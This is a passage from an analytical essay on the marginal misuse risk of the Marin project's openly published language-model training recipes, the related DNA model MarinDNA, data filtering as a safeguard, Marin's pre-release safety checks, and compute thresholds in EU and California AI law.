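Liang also said in the interview that there was little compelling evidence that open models added much risk, compared with existing technology, for most kinds of misuse. He said that the evidence could change and that people should keep checking it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which Liang co-wrote, developed this comparison, known as marginal risk. Models have improved greatly since the interview, so his 2024 judgment doesn't settle the question for the models of late 2026.

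Published recipes should be compared with the weights that people can already download. In August 2026, Stanford HAI described Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most powerful open-weight models so far. Someone who wants to misuse a strong model can download one of these and try to remove its safeguards.

Repeating Marin's 535B run instead would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours. At $4 per hour, an invented but plausible price, the run would cost nearly $6 million and produce a base model that still needed post-training. Marin's models also lag behind the best open-weight ones, so the recipe gives this person almost no extra capability, even if the misuse would be serious.

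Kimi K3 is not easy to use either. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, about five times as much as Marin 535B's. But people without enough hardware for it can download smaller open-weight models, and running one costs far less than training a new model.

The recipe is more useful to a company or government that has a large cluster but little experience. Ai2 puts exploratory work at up to 82% of the total effort, so a recipe that replaced all of it could cut the effort to as little as 18%. Real savings would be smaller, because the new team would have different chips and data and would still have to run its own tests.

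A team using Marin's published recipe would save effort mainly by drawing on Marin's earlier experience. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the last series of test models before the 535B run, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, used only about 1% of the computation planned for the main run. Repeating those tests would therefore take little computation, but Marin needed about two years to learn which tests to run and what had gone wrong in the 8B and 32B models.

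Even a fivefold saving wouldn't bring such a team to the frontier. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and Artzi points out that volunteers can contribute labour to a software project but not electricity and chips. A team that follows Marin's recipe would most likely produce a weaker model than those it could have downloaded. It might still want to train its own, for example because a government doesn't trust foreign weights or wants staff who can train the next model. The experience gained that way is probably these recipes' largest contribution to general capability, and the hardest to measure.

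This estimate depends on the weights of strong models remaining available. Stanford HAI reports that the US administration was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models. If governments stopped new releases, people would keep their old copies but rely more on recipes to get better models. The marginal risk of a recipe could therefore rise years after its publication, when its developers could no longer withdraw it.

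Age reduces a recipe's commercial value more than its danger. Snowball's base model beat Marin 32B with a tenth of the computation, so few people would now want to repeat the older run. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous, a recipe that reaches it remains dangerous after a better one appears, and cheaper chips make it easier to follow.

The same reasoning applies to leaving out a safety filter. Retraining a *Deep Ignorance* model without the filter would take more than 1,800 times as many tokens as the further training that the filtered models withstood. Few people would pay for that while capable models trained without such filters are free. But if every leading developer filtered its data, a published recipe would offer a way around the filters that open weights alone would not.

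### Who has used the work so far

Apple, Salesforce, Snowflake and MosaicML all trained models on RedPajama. They gave something back by publishing the weights, though less than RedPajama had given them. Together AI offers Marin's first assistant to customers who rent dedicated machines, according to its *Marin 8B Instruct* page, and NVIDIA also hosts Marin 8B. Both companies use a finished Marin model to attract business, which they could do with any open-weight model under a permissive licence.

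Closed developers that train on RedPajama or copy a setting from Marin have no reason to announce it, and the lawsuits over Books3 gave them a good reason not to discuss their data. The known users are therefore mostly companies open enough to name their sources, and we can't infer from them how much closed developers use the two projects.

Download counts give some indication of how much Marin's weights are used. Hugging Face showed 3,352 downloads in a month for Marin's 8B base model and 2,272 for its 32B model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B had about six million a month in 2025. Few people seem to get their capability from Marin's weights. The counts leave out people who read the retrospectives and apply the lessons elsewhere, which is the use that matters most here.

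Open developers can also benefit from closed developers' spending. Some American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Artzi notes that the accusations are disputed, but argues that if they are true, the resulting open models depend partly on work that the closed companies paid for.

### MarinDNA

A recipe may add more in biology. Open Athena used Marin's software and methods to train MarinDNA, a model trained on DNA instead of human language. Open Athena reports that MarinDNA, with about a billion parameters, is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a well-known DNA model, and took about 1,980 times less computation to train.

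A DNA model reads sequences of four letters, A, C, G and T, and predicts each letter from those before it. Researchers can use the predictions to judge whether a change of one letter is likely to cause disease. A common method compares the probabilities of the original and the changed sequence:

score = ln p(changed) − ln p(original)

If a model gives the original sequence 90 times the probability of the changed one, the score is −ln 90, or about −4.5. Such a low score suggests that evolution has rarely tolerated the change, so it may be harmful.

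An estimate from published figures gives a saving in computation close to the reported one. According to its model card, as copied by the hosting company FriendliAI, MarinDNA has 1.12 billion parameters and trained on 166 billion DNA letters. At the usual six FLOPs per parameter per letter, its training took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Evo 2 trained on 9 trillion letters, according to NVIDIA, so its large version took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly as much as Marin's 535B run. That is about 1,900 times as much as MarinDNA.

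The claim that the two models are competitive is based on a statistical tie, reported in the card, on one set of tests about genetic changes that cause inherited diseases. The tie means that these tests could not separate the models, which does not show that they are equally good. MarinDNA also reads at most 255 letters at once, compared with up to a million for Evo 2, and many genetic effects depend on longer stretches, according to the card.

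Much of the saving probably comes from this narrower purpose. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life. MarinDNA's developers chose a few kinds of sequence, starting with the protein-coding parts of genes and the regions on either side of them. They later added enhancers, which help control when genes are active, and RNA sequences that don't code for proteins. A small model trained on the most informative sequences can match a large general one on a test suited to that training, but it doesn't replace the larger model for other tasks.

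Marin's methods helped in developing MarinDNA, according to Gonzalo Benegas, one of its developers. In Bushwick (2026), *Meet Our Team*, an interview on Open Athena's own website, he recalls that he had earlier tried to train larger DNA models by guessing their settings, and that training became unstable. At Open Athena, his colleague Eric Czech led the work of choosing settings for large models from small experiments, as Marin does for language models, and larger models became trainable. This is unusually direct testimony that published know-how can lead to new capability, but Benegas is describing his employer's work, and nobody has compared MarinDNA with a similar model trained without Marin's methods.

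The methods also work on other DNA. MarinDNA's developers have trained experimental models from scratch on the genomes of flowering plants and released them. These models have about 973 million parameters and read 8,192 letters of DNA at a time.

### Leaving data out for safety

A team led by the nonprofit Arc Institute and Nvidia, with collaborators at Stanford and elsewhere, developed Evo 2. To reduce the risk of misuse, the team left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data. They then checked the result, and ScienceBlog reports that the exclusion worked as intended. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* calls the model fully open. The developers combined openness with a safety measure by limiting what they trained the model on. They also published the training data, so outsiders can check that the viruses were left out.

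Such an exclusion protects the released model, but it doesn't bind anyone who trains a different one. Much of the protection comes from the cost of training. Evo 2's developers used 2,048 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the largest version. At the speed Marin reached in its 535B run, a single GPU could do the computation to train a model like MarinDNA in about 26 days. Training small models is often a less efficient use of chips, but many university laboratories could still afford it.

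This does not show that MarinDNA is dangerous. Predicting which human mutations cause disease is a different task from designing something harmful, and Evo 2's poor results on the excluded viruses suggest that ability does not transfer freely from one kind of genome to another. Evo 2 was already open, so someone who only wanted to use a DNA model gained little from MarinDNA. But the cost of building specialised models has fallen, which matters for a safeguard that relies partly on that cost.

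MarinDNA's card recommends the model for genome research and warns against using it for medical decisions. Its list of limitations covers the short input, unusual symbols in the data and results that vary with the scoring method, but not misuse. The developers may well have judged that risk to be low, which would be reasonable for this model, but a short explanation would have let others check their reasoning.

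Benegas is also working on making Marin's language model better at biology. He says there is no real public knowledge of how to do this, although closed models are improving quickly. A successful Marin recipe would therefore give people knowledge they can't now get from open projects. The comparison with Kimi K3 would be less reassuring in this case, because people can't learn from its weights how to teach biology to another model.

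### What Marin checks before publishing

The model cards for Marin 8B and 32B are candid about the lack of safety testing and advise against letting the models act without supervision. Releasing the models without that testing probably did little harm, because both were weaker than others that anyone could download at the time.

Marin has not clearly documented a safety check for its later models either. Feuer describes a detailed evaluation policy for Snowball, but it is meant to let outsiders audit claims about the model's quality. Hall and Dial focus mainly on stability, speed and the forecast loss in their accounts of the 535B run. The team may have done tests that these accounts don't describe.

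Even supporters of open release ask for more than this. The AI Frontiers essay suggests that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation and document their decision to release. Özcan and colleagues go further and want the openness of a release to depend on evidence of its safety. Marin could meet the first standard with fairly little extra work, since public tests such as WMDP-Bio exist and the team already evaluates its checkpoints.

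A developer that works in private can test the finished model before deciding what to publish. Marin put the 535B model's architecture, data plan and forecast on GitHub when training had barely begun. If a test in November had found a dangerous ability, the team could have withheld the final weights, but by then anyone could have copied the plan. With open development, a safety check would have to come before the large run and be based on smaller models. *Deep Ignorance* and the Delphi forecasts suggest that such a check would work better for factual knowledge than for rare or deceptive behaviour.

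The public plan at least gave outside researchers time to ask the team to filter some of the data or add a safety test.

### The legal thresholds

Marin's 535B run is well below the compute thresholds for the strictest duties in the best-known AI laws. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and an open-source licence no longer exempts the developer from the act's documentation rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

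| | FLOPs | Marin 535B as a share | Time on Marin's 768 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | | 11 weeks |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 25% | 44 weeks |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 2.5% | more than 8 years |

Huxiu reports that the original plan was slightly larger, at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, but that makes no practical difference. Neither law's frontier rules would require Marin to test the 535B model before publishing it, unless the European Commission designated the model a systemic risk on other grounds, as it can for models below its threshold.

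The AI Frontiers essay calls such thresholds arbitrary and warns that developers just above them face uncertain liability. The thresholds can also miss capable models, because they measure training compute rather than capability. If the 6.7-fold theoretical speedup of Marin's 129B model also held for the 535B model, a dense model trained with the Delphi recipe would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it. That is above the European threshold, while the 535B model is far below it.

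Published recipes widen this gap for everyone who follows them. A builder can use Marin's methods to train a better model without crossing either threshold, and neither law appears to hold a recipe's publisher responsible for what others train with it.
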